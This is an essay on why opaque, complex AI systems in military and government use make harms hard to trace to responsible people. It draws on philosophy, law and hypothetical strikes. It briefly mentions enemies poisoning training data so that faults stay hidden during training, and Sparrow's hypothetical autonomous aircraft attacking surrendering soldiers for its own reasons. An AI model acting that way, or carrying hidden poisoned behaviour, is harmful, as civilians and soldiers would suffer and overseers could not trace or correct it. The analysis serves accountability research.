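# Why opaque and complex AI systems make it hard to trace responsibility in government and military use

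## What it takes to trace a decision to a person

Government agencies and armed forces increasingly act on the output of machine-learning systems, which engineers build by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules. When such an action harms someone, an investigator has to work backwards from the harm to the people whose decisions led to it. An opaque model can make this difficult because people may be unable to find out why it gave a particular output. The organisation around the model can also make it difficult, because there may be so many contractors, data suppliers, software versions and layers of approval that nobody can tell who decided what, even if each part is simple.

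By late 2026 these systems were in routine use. More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, the US military's AI-enabled battlefield management system, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A month after that report, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). By then it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Militaries use such software for tasks such as scanning satellite images for unusual activity, translating intercepted messages, scoring people by how likely they are to belong to an enemy force, and recognising objects in drone video. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a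 group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates these uses through a fictional attack built from technology that the two organisations say is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

Among civilian agencies, the US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems in its inventory, from clinical tools to benefits processing (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The federal personnel office has told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably exempt from the stricter risk rules (FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). An Agriculture Department IT official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

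Most of these are decision-support systems, in which the software recommends, ranks or summarises and a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, though it may use the same model. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque object detector that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If security staff use it as an adviser, someone reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the detector is part of an autonomous weapon that is out of its operators' communication range, the same error leads to an attack that nobody can halt.

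Decision support also gives an investigator an identifiable person between the system's output and the harm. With the autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be the decision to launch, which someone made without this victim in mind. But the decision-support example assumes that the reviewer has footage and time to look at it. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind a risk score and cannot read the dialect of the intercepted text.

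### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They concern what caused the outcome, who had a duty to prevent it, who is to blame, and who is legally liable to punishment or payment.

Under their broad test for causation, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If an outdated map and a hasty approval together produce a wrongful strike, and neither would have done so alone, both are causes, regardless of which was more important. A trained model or a storm can also be a cause in this sense.

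Duties attach to roles. On this account, a duty is fair if it is clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Requiring an officer to personally verify several hundred recommendations in a shift is unfair because the task is not achievable.

A person is to blame for an outcome only if they helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care owed to others. Opaque systems make the consequences harder to foresee, since an operator who cannot tell when a model will fail may foresee very little.

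Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Liability for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. An employer can also owe compensation for an employee's wrong, even if none of its managers did anything blameworthy. Porter and colleagues leave out public law, the rules that govern public bodies. That is sensible for their purposes, but the omission matters when the defendant is a government agency.

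Under this scheme, causation is necessary for both blame and liability but sufficient for neither. The machine can bear neither, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. In practice, causation, blame and liability can fall on different parties. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment, and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures.

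Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the data, system versions, decisions and people that produced it. Official definitions differ on whether the records must lead to a person. Under the Pentagon's "Traceable" principle, reproduced in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), relevant personnel should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", with auditable methods and documentation. An agency could meet that standard without being able to name whoever approved a given output. The US standards institute NIST goes further in a security principle quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), which requires that an action be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it happens. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) argues that the records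 must also cover how people created the system and for what purpose.

The next step is responsibility attribution, which means deciding which person, organisation or state must answer for the outcome. This requires a standard of judgement as well as an account of the causes. For example, investigators might learn from a perfect log that a captain approved a strike in forty seconds, but they would still need a standard to judge whether that was too short.

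*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) sets out the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can ask questions, pass judgement and bring consequences. The explanation depends on two sorts of records, which Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish in *Accountability Capture* (2025). Records *from* a system describe its inputs, its outputs and the actions of its users, while records *about* a system describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. Logging software can collect much of what comes from a system, but records about it exist only if people write them down and keep them. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) makes the related point that answerability "depends upon a human chain of responsibility".

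### Opacity and complexity

A conventional program for spotting military warehouses might contain a line that flags any building larger than 500 square metres within 100 metres of a road. An investigator can find that line and ask who wrote it, when, and on whose instructions.

A neural network contains no such line. It is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve:

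$$y = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is one more adjustable number and $g$ is the curve. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The weights usually start out random. A training program then feeds in an image that a person has labelled, compares the network's output with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and the image can redo the calculation and see every multiplication. But the file contains no entry for "covered truck" or "guarded gate", and no engineer chose the weights one by one. People did choose the examples, the labels, the measure of error and when to stop training, so those are the choices an investigator can hope to find.

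In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how a system works. The second is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read the code even when it is available. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts huge numbers of quantities at once, and human reasoning, which uses a few meaningful factors at a time. A court can order disclosure to deal with secrecy and appoint an expert to explain unfamiliar code. *AI's "Black Box" Problem* argues that the law has long dealt with proprietary and complicated systems, and that only systems that are opaque by nature present it with a new problem.

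Wood and Rebera point out that even a specialist who could in principle understand a model may have too many weights to examine, or engineers may retrain the model before the review is over. They conclude that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. "In principle" is perhaps too strong, because one of their reasons is that the relevant mathematics may not yet be known, and research could remove that obstacle.

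Complexity can make a decision hard to trace even when no part of the system is opaque. Suppose a tax agency supplies income figures, a contractor's script matches them to claimants by name and date of birth, and a benefits office's rule stops payments to anyone above an income limit. A clerk could read each rule in five minutes, but if nobody kept the version of the script that ran that day or recorded who had changed it, nobody can trace the decision. Conversely, an agency that keeps a sealed copy of an opaque model, the exact inputs and a signed approval may be able to name everyone involved, even if no one can explain the model's score.

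### One recommendation, seven stages

In a hypothetical case, an army's decision-support system marks a roadside warehouse as a probable munitions store, and a commander approves a strike. The building is actually a food depot, and the strike kills four workers.

The investigation starts with data collection, years earlier, when a contractor labelled aerial photographs. The contractor's supervisor wrote a guide telling staff to mark any guarded building with covered trucks as military storage. An investigator needs that guide, the images and a record of who labelled them. Horvitz and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommend documenting why and how the data was collected, whom it came from, and any caveats about reusing it.

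An engineer trained several versions of the model and kept the one with the best test results. The test images mostly showed desert, but the war is being fought on farmland. The records that matter are the saved weights, the training settings and the test report, including its counts of false alarms and misses and the testers' assumptions about where the army would use the model.

Next, an integrator at a software firm connected the model to a map database and a feed of phone locations. The map was two years old and listed the depot as vacant. For this step, the investigator wants a list of every connected source with its version and date, and the name of whoever decided the map was good enough to use.

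After analysts complained about missed sites, an officer at headquarters changed the system's configuration, lowering the alert threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, and the warehouse scored 0.74. Tracing that decision requires a change log with the old and new values, the officer and the reason. The log must also show that this configuration and this version of the model were running on the day, which commercial tools do poorly. Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI models. None of them, by default, recorded a fingerprint computed from the full working configuration: model version, instructions, tools, retrieval settings and runtime settings. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms assigned version numbers, but they referred to versions by labels that someone can later reassign to a different version. The survey covers vendors' public documentation and default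 settings, so a careful agency could do better, and a classified military system may already do so.

An interface designer chose to display everything above the threshold as a red marker reading "pattern confirmed", without the score or the age of the map. A design document would show how the screen was meant to look, but to establish what the commander could have known, the investigator needs a capture of the screen at that minute.

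When a commander approves an AI system's recommendation ninety seconds after opening it, the log should record who approved it, when, and what evidence they opened. Horvitz and colleagues suggest cryptographic access controls so that users cannot later deny having accessed the system. Automatic logging records the approval but not the reasons for it, which, as Chappidi and colleagues note, usually have to come from the user. Unless the commander wrote those reasons down at the time, an investigator has to rely on a later account that may be misremembered or self-serving.

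The last step is the action, in which a drone crew carried out the order. The relevant records are the order, the weapon-release log, the video and the post-strike assessment. The video matters most if it shows sacks of flour on the loading dock before the release, because the crew's own duty would then be in question.

A benefits agency has much the same chain, with a caseworker in the commander's place and a stopped payment instead of a strike.

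The four questions can be applied to the warehouse strike. The lowered threshold was a cause, since the marker would never have appeared at 0.9. If a current map or a longer look would also have stopped the strike, then the integrator's choice and the commander's approval were causes too. Duties depend on job descriptions, orders and contracts. Blame depends on what each person could have known, and liability depends on which law applies. The only important fact inside the model is why this building scored 0.74 and not 0.6. That could matter a great deal to the engineer, whose defence may be that nobody could have predicted the score. Most of the other evidence is in documents, provided that somebody created them, kept them and will hand them over.

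Writers disagree about why a decision is hard to trace to a person. One view is that when nobody could foresee or control what the model would do, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being responsible. A second is that so many people around the model contribute a little that none of them seems to have made the decision. Kroll (2018) defends a third view in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, that people can build software to be understood, and that institutions create the black box when they choose not to keep or release the records.

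## The view that opaque models leave no one responsible

Philosophers were writing about a responsibility gap long before Maven existed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) first described how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and an operator who runs it as specified takes over control and is responsible for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because nobody can specify in advance what they will do.

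One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lifts have changed their own settings since leaving the factory, so it can no longer predict or control what they will do in a given situation, even if it can prove mathematically that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum. In another example, a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain drives into a hole, although no operator gave a command that sent it there.

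Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the same worry to war. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over their action and its consequences.
2. Some learning systems behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. So when that behaviour causes harm, neither the makers nor the users are responsible.
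4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Most of this view comes from Matthias, but the argument about the machine comes from Sparrow. The two drew different conclusions. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He wrote that an army that kills when nobody can answer for it treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

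### Sparrow's case against each candidate

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns from experience may make choices its programmers did not encourage and could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

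Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with other weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target and is held responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which could be responsible only if punishing it made sense. Sparrow assumes that punishment must cause suffering, and people would have to take the machine's suffering seriously enough to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a person in danger. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach this point. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers,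 who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to answer for what they do.

The step about the commander matters most here, and Sparrow qualifies it. He says that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict its actions, the comparison with artillery may be close enough for the commander to remain responsible. His argument applies only to a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs and desires. An image classifier with millions of unexplained weights is opaque, but it isn't autonomous in that sense. Sparrow's paper therefore gives less support than it first appears to give to the claim that *opacity* leaves nobody responsible.

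Sparrow raises a version of the problem for decision support. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display in which software has labelled each object as friend or foe and estimated the threat. He leaves open whether the pilot is still responsible for shooting if the label is wrong. The pilot makes the final decision but has no independent way of checking the label in the time available.

### Which premise opacity supports

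Opacity mainly supports the second premise, about foresight and control. Matthias says that nobody can read a neural network as they would a conventional program, so people can only feed in test cases and observe the outputs. He worries most that they cannot see what is missing from the network. If the network also keeps learning while in use, earlier test results may no longer apply.

A model can be unreadable without changing after it is deployed. The lifts kept changing after installation, but the model in the hypothetical warehouse strike did not, so the army ran the same file that the engineer had tested. Tests of a fixed model can miss things, especially if the test images show desert and the war is on farmland, but they do test the model that is used. Whether they give people enough foresight depends on what a responsible person needs to foresee.

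Blame seems to require being able to foresee the type of error a model makes, not each output. A gunner cannot predict exactly where the next shell will land, but is still to blame for shelling a village because the gunner knows roughly how widely the shells scatter. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that the warehouse model would give this particular food depot a score of 0.74, but its type of error could be known. For example, tests might show that it mistakes guarded civilian buildings for munitions stores, more often on farmland, and at roughly what rate. A commander who knew this, or could have learned it from the test report, could foresee that a strike might hit a civilian depot. Criminal law often requires more than foresight, such as intent.

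Matthias anticipated something like this objection. In a footnote, he says that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that an overall success rate doesn't show what the failures will look like. But another of his examples suggests that more specific knowledge does help. Engineers designed a system for detecting lung cancer so that it would rarely miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the limitations were clear beforehand, because society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. If so, somebody made that decision, and an investigator can ask who made it and what they knew, which looks more like a transfer of responsibility than a gap.

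An explanation produced a year after the strike cannot give the commander foresight on the day, but it can show whether foresight was available. Suppose engineers find that the model relied heavily on covered trucks, as the labelling guide had encouraged. A competent tester might have been expected to try the model on food depots, which also have covered trucks. If the score instead came from some obscure combination of shadows and roof angles, the tester has a much better defence. Explanations therefore matter as evidence about blame, even where people can be blamed without one.

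This leaves the argument with only the cases in which no one could have foreseen even the type of error after reasonable testing. Such cases may well exist. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque detector may not know what mistakes it could make, and so cannot choose limits on its use that would guard against them. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow offers evidence on how often this happens.

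### Four gaps, and what opacity does to each

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that this meaning is too narrow and that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps.

This view concerns the *culpability gap*, where people have acted wrongly or caused an avoidable harm but each has a legitimate excuse. Opacity widens the gap by making the usual conditions for culpability (intention, foreseeability and control) harder to meet. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations produced harms for which no individual was clearly culpable long before machine learning.

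A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic system may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Blame may not be at issue, since the diagnosis may be correct. Opacity has its most direct effect here, because the missing reason is inside the model and the doctor has no other to give. A caseworker who stops a payment because of an unexplained fraud score is in the same position.

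Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term *public accountability gap* for cases where a public official cannot give an explanation to a court, a parliament or an auditor. An opaque model can widen this gap too, but they put as much weight on other causes, such as contractors who will not disclose how their software works, and programmers and data analysts who now exercise discretion that once belonged to officials dealing with the public. An agency could replace its neural network with a readable list of rules and still have this gap if a contractor kept the list secret.

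The *active responsibility gap* concerns the period before any harm occurs. People who design or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine soldiers who know the law but use a new AI weapon illegally because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors. Opacity contributes least to this gap because the failure comes from inadequate training and pressure, though opacity may make training harder.

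These distinctions explain why making a model explainable would help with some problems much more than others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. Even if a complex system can be explained, only a few specialists may come to understand it, slowly and after the event. Explainability isn't always necessary, because a person can be to blame for using a system they knew they did not understand.

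### Answering for the decision to deploy

That last thought is the basis of the most common reply to Matthias and Sparrow. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders do have control over the harm that autonomous weapons cause. On his account, roughly, a commander has control if the harm depends on whether they give the order, and would also depend on it in similar situations. The commander need not steer the weapon or choose its targets. The account applies only where there was a real alternative, such as keeping the weapon on the ground without a comparable risk of harm.

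This seems right about control. The commander in the warehouse case could have refused to approve the strike, and the unexplained 0.74 doesn't change that. But the first premise also concerns knowledge, which Himmelreich deliberately sets aside and which opacity undermines. The commander saw only the red marker, and a person can fully control a decision while being badly misinformed about it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly fill this gap. They argue that a military commander with sufficient knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that then kills civilians unlawfully. The commander doesn't need to know how the system will fail, only that nobody can confidently predict how it will behave. They apply the same reasoning to the manager of a car company who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road, but are less sure about engineers, who have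 less say over whether the product is released. The reasoning applies to people who knew the system was unpredictable or ignored obvious signs of it, but not to a junior officer whose superiors issued the system and said it was reliable. In that case, it may well apply to the superiors.

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, separates easy cases from hard ones. Responsibility is easy to assign when an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, or when an operator uses it for an unlawful attack. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Königs and others, Oimann defines a hard case as one in which the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. An investigator can still question the person who decided to deploy the weapon. That person can explain the decision and perhaps owes the victims an apology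 or compensation. But if the risk was a reasonable one to take, it is hard to see what they are to blame for.

Some philosophers accept this view but deny that it matters much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and societies tolerate this if engineers have made the risk as low as technologically feasible and no group bears an unfair share of it.

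There are two good objections to the comparison. Sparrow grants that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident in war, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this the *typical* result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but dispute what counts as reasonable care with AI. If the standard is "as low as technologically feasible", engineers will in effect decide whether engineers were careful enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of what was reasonable. For the warehouse model, someone would have to decide how many civilian buildings per hundred alerts is tolerable, and it isn't obvious that the contractor should.

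### Who benefits from an explanation?

Both the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross have listed explainability as important in military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that it helps weapon users much. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and its user needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Soldiers learn this in training without becoming engineers. Wood argues that the same holds for opaque systems, and that a user who can reliably predict when a system will fail can use it responsibly without knowing why. In his view, explanations are more useful to designers and to the troubleshooters who have to find out what went wrong. They may even be harmful for users if they give the impression that the system leaves little room for mistakes.

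This fits the earlier point that blame depends on foreseeing types of error. It also suggests that ignorance of a model's inner workings is a poor excuse for an officer who had good information about its failures.

Wood's argument only partly answers the gap argument. It assumes that users can learn when the system fails, which is in doubt when an opaque model is used in an unfamiliar place. An investigator is also in a different position from a user. Working out whether the fault lay with the labels, the training or the threshold is much the same job as that of Wood's troubleshooter, and an accurate explanation would help. Wood also assumes that the people developing and deploying the system act in good faith. That may be fair in an essay on responsible use, but an inquiry into four deaths cannot take it for granted.

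### People are opaque too

Armies have assigned responsibility for centuries, even though an officer cannot see inside a sergeant's head. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses this to argue that trust does not require transparency, because people trust colleagues whose mental processes are hidden from them, and handlers trust dogs. Matthias had already noticed this similarity between people and opaque systems, and remarked that examinations, psychological tests and even rituals of introduction are ways of coping with our inability to look into each other's minds.

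The comparison refutes the crude version of the gap argument, which holds that an unreadable mechanism anywhere in the chain is enough to destroy responsibility. It is much less helpful for identifying who should answer. If a sergeant shoots a prisoner for reasons nobody else could have guessed, the sergeant is still responsible. An inquiry can question the sergeant, compare the answers with other evidence, and recommend punishment. If a model takes the sergeant's place, the opacity may be no worse, but there is no longer an obvious person to hold responsible. Dogs are therefore a more useful comparison than colleagues, because a dog, like a model, is not put on trial for what it does.

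### Training handlers

In the same paper, Wood proposes that armed forces treat people who work with opaque AI as handlers rather than "users", like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A dog handler doesn't know the mechanisms behind the dog's behaviour, but knows its habits, recognises the situations in which it is liable to misbehave, and is responsible for the decision to take off its muzzle.

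An AI handler would start work while engineers were still training the system. The handler would learn what data they were using, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order the handler to use the system for a task. But the handler would have to judge whether using it was lawful and stop any strike that was too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining.

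Of the replies considered here, only this one is meant to create the knowledge that is missing according to the gap argument. Someone who had spent months trying to break the warehouse model would probably have discovered that it confuses food depots with munitions stores. The reply also weakens Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to blame officers for a machine's choices, because the handler is trained, has accepted the role and may refuse.

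This would be hard to do in practice. A dog changes slowly, whereas engineers may replace a model within weeks, and experience with the old version may mislead a handler about the new one. It is also hard to imagine more than 100,000 Maven personnel each helping to train the models they rely on. Wood himself lists limits to the analogy. A fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, while a dog's bad behavior is limited to that dog. AI can also fail because of electronic warfare or poisoned training data, and an enemy who poisons the data will presumably try to make sure that nothing looks wrong during training. People may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

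A more basic worry is that an army could appoint handlers without training them. Naming a handler for every system would make someone formally responsible for every error. But if that person had never seen the test results and could not realistically refuse an order, they would be a scapegoat, and the gap in culpability would remain. Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and says it will take empirical research to find out whether explanations help or hinder such teams.

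### Practical judgement

Wood and Rebera focus on the moment before deployment. They argue that, other things being equal, people should not deploy an opaque system, and that a commander should first look for a predictable system or a human subordinate who could do the job. They allow an exception because they see judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may expect to run out of it before making all the critical decisions. It may then be responsible to give an opaque system some task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save human judgement for the rest.

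They add that the less a commander understands a system, the tighter the restrictions should be on where and when it operates. Someone without a minimal understanding of its possible mistakes should not deploy it at all, and superiors should take the decision away from subordinates who lack the judgement to make it.

This gives investigators a standard for assessing the decision to deploy. They can ask whether the commander considered the alternatives, understood the system well enough to set limits, and actually set any. Asking these questions doesn't require examining the model's inner workings, and a commander who has no answers can plausibly be blamed.

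The central test is much harder for outsiders to apply. Whether the commander was about to run out of judgement depends on the commander's own assessment of their state of mind, which Wood and Rebera say no general rule can capture. A reckless officer could say afterwards that the situation was overwhelming, and this would be difficult to disprove. Wood and Rebera also say that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This standard is odd, because if the opaque system does something unexpected late in the day, the person who has to notice and intervene will be close to exhaustion.

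The handler and practical-judgement proposals both work best when one person knows the system, decides to use it and can set its limits. In the warehouse strike, different people held these roles. Better judgement might have led the commander to ask for the footage, but it could not have revealed decisions that others had made months earlier and that the screen did not show.

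## The view that the wider system hides who decided

The decisions missing from the commander's screen are an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands, long before armies used machine learning. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In the warehouse strike, everyone involved before the commander could truthfully say that they never decided to attack that building, and a readable model would not have changed that.

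When it is unclear who made a decision, people usually blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, but did not conclude that nobody is responsible. Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

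### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is responsible for a harm. A software company may have nobody in charge of every development decision. Separate teams write separate modules, the modules depend on other companies' software, and the hardware can also fail. The person whose action most visibly led to the harm often did not make the decision behind it.

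The second is the habit of treating bugs as an unavoidable part of software and therefore nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model will always get some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say they expected some errors, but somebody chose to accept those errors, as with Matthias's lung-cancer system.

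People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights over their products but disclaim responsibility for harm in the licence terms. They may also cite trade secrecy to block audits.

These barriers reinforce one another. If a vendor can call an error a bug, and its contract disclaims liability for bugs, it has little reason to find out which of its teams introduced the error.

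### What AI adds

Programmers have always used other people's modules, but AI developers also reuse entire trained models, each built by many people. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies design these models for general use, while the people who adopt them have a specific task in mind. If the original developer never made clear what the model was suitable for, that developer may deserve some of the blame for a bad use.

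Suppose an army uses a commercial language model to summarise field reports for its target files. One company trained the base model, a general-purpose model that others build on. A second company fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here old field reports from a data supplier. Most of those reports ended in boilerplate, so the model learned to cut endings first. An integrator connected the model to the army's databases and capped each summary at 100 words because analysts had complained about long ones. The cloud host that runs the model then installs an updated version, which writes slightly longer sentences. The next day, a patrol mentions in the last paragraph of its report that a disused police station has reopened as a clinic. The old version would have had room for that sentence, but the new one leaves it out, so the building stays on the target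 list.

Everyone involved could show that their part worked. The new sentences are clear, the summaries do well in the second company's tests, the word limit is what the analysts wanted, and the host installed the update on schedule. If an investigator asks each of them what went wrong, they may all truthfully answer that nothing went wrong on their side. If the system also included several AI agents passing work to one another, the investigator would have even more places to look.

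Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen even when everything works as intended. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. One example is a model that US health-care providers used to allocate care to high-risk patients. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would cause it.

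The same paper also gives evidence that such failures can be foreseen, even in complex systems. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters are freak accidents. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. In a large organisation, knowledge of a risk can be spread among people who don't talk to each other or who have reasons not to act. That makes it harder to say who should have stopped the launch, even though the failure was foreseeable.

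### The integrator

In the summary example, the integrator's word limit is easy to overlook, because it belongs neither to the model nor to the analyst who read the summary. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that this is typical. Integrators go unnoticed as long as they do their job well, and when military AI goes wrong, people blame "design faults" or "user error" and so look at the developers or the users.

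They draw a historical comparison with codes. A cipher can be mathematically sound and still fail because of how people use it. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept reusing the same codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that it was planning to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues think better integration, and especially better user training, would have prevented this.

Integrators can be hard to find because they may be military staff, contractor employees or temporary consultants. They may also have had little power, since senior officers and politicians can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues cite US military planning software from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer but more complex method. If an integrator removes the map's date from the screen in response to a similar request, an investigator needs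 to know who asked for the change as well as who made it.

Müller and colleagues make a conceptual argument about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. But targeting software also needs integrators, and there seems to be no reason why their decisions would be easier to see there.

### Dependence on a vendor

Some of the people whose decisions matter are outside the armed forces. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a commercial supplier can affect military decisions without formal authority over them. The supplier can build limits on use into the model, update it in ways that change which mistakes it makes, or withdraw access. The supplier may also be the only party able to find out why the model refused a request or left something out. Over time, officers may adapt their habits to what the product does easily.

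A dispute in early 2026 made this dependence public. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about limits on using the models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *War without accountability* (Contreras, 2026) reports that federal courts had issued conflicting rulings by April. Whichever side was right, the people who write a supplier's usage policy are deciding what a military system will do, and they are not in the chain of command.

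Contreras, writing partly in response to this dispute and partly to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, concludes that AI is fragmenting responsibility among states, contractors and vendors until it becomes too diffuse to enforce. The argument rests on how the defence industry is organised. That makes the conclusion plausible, but showing it is true would require tracing particular strikes through all these organisations and finding no one who could be held responsible.

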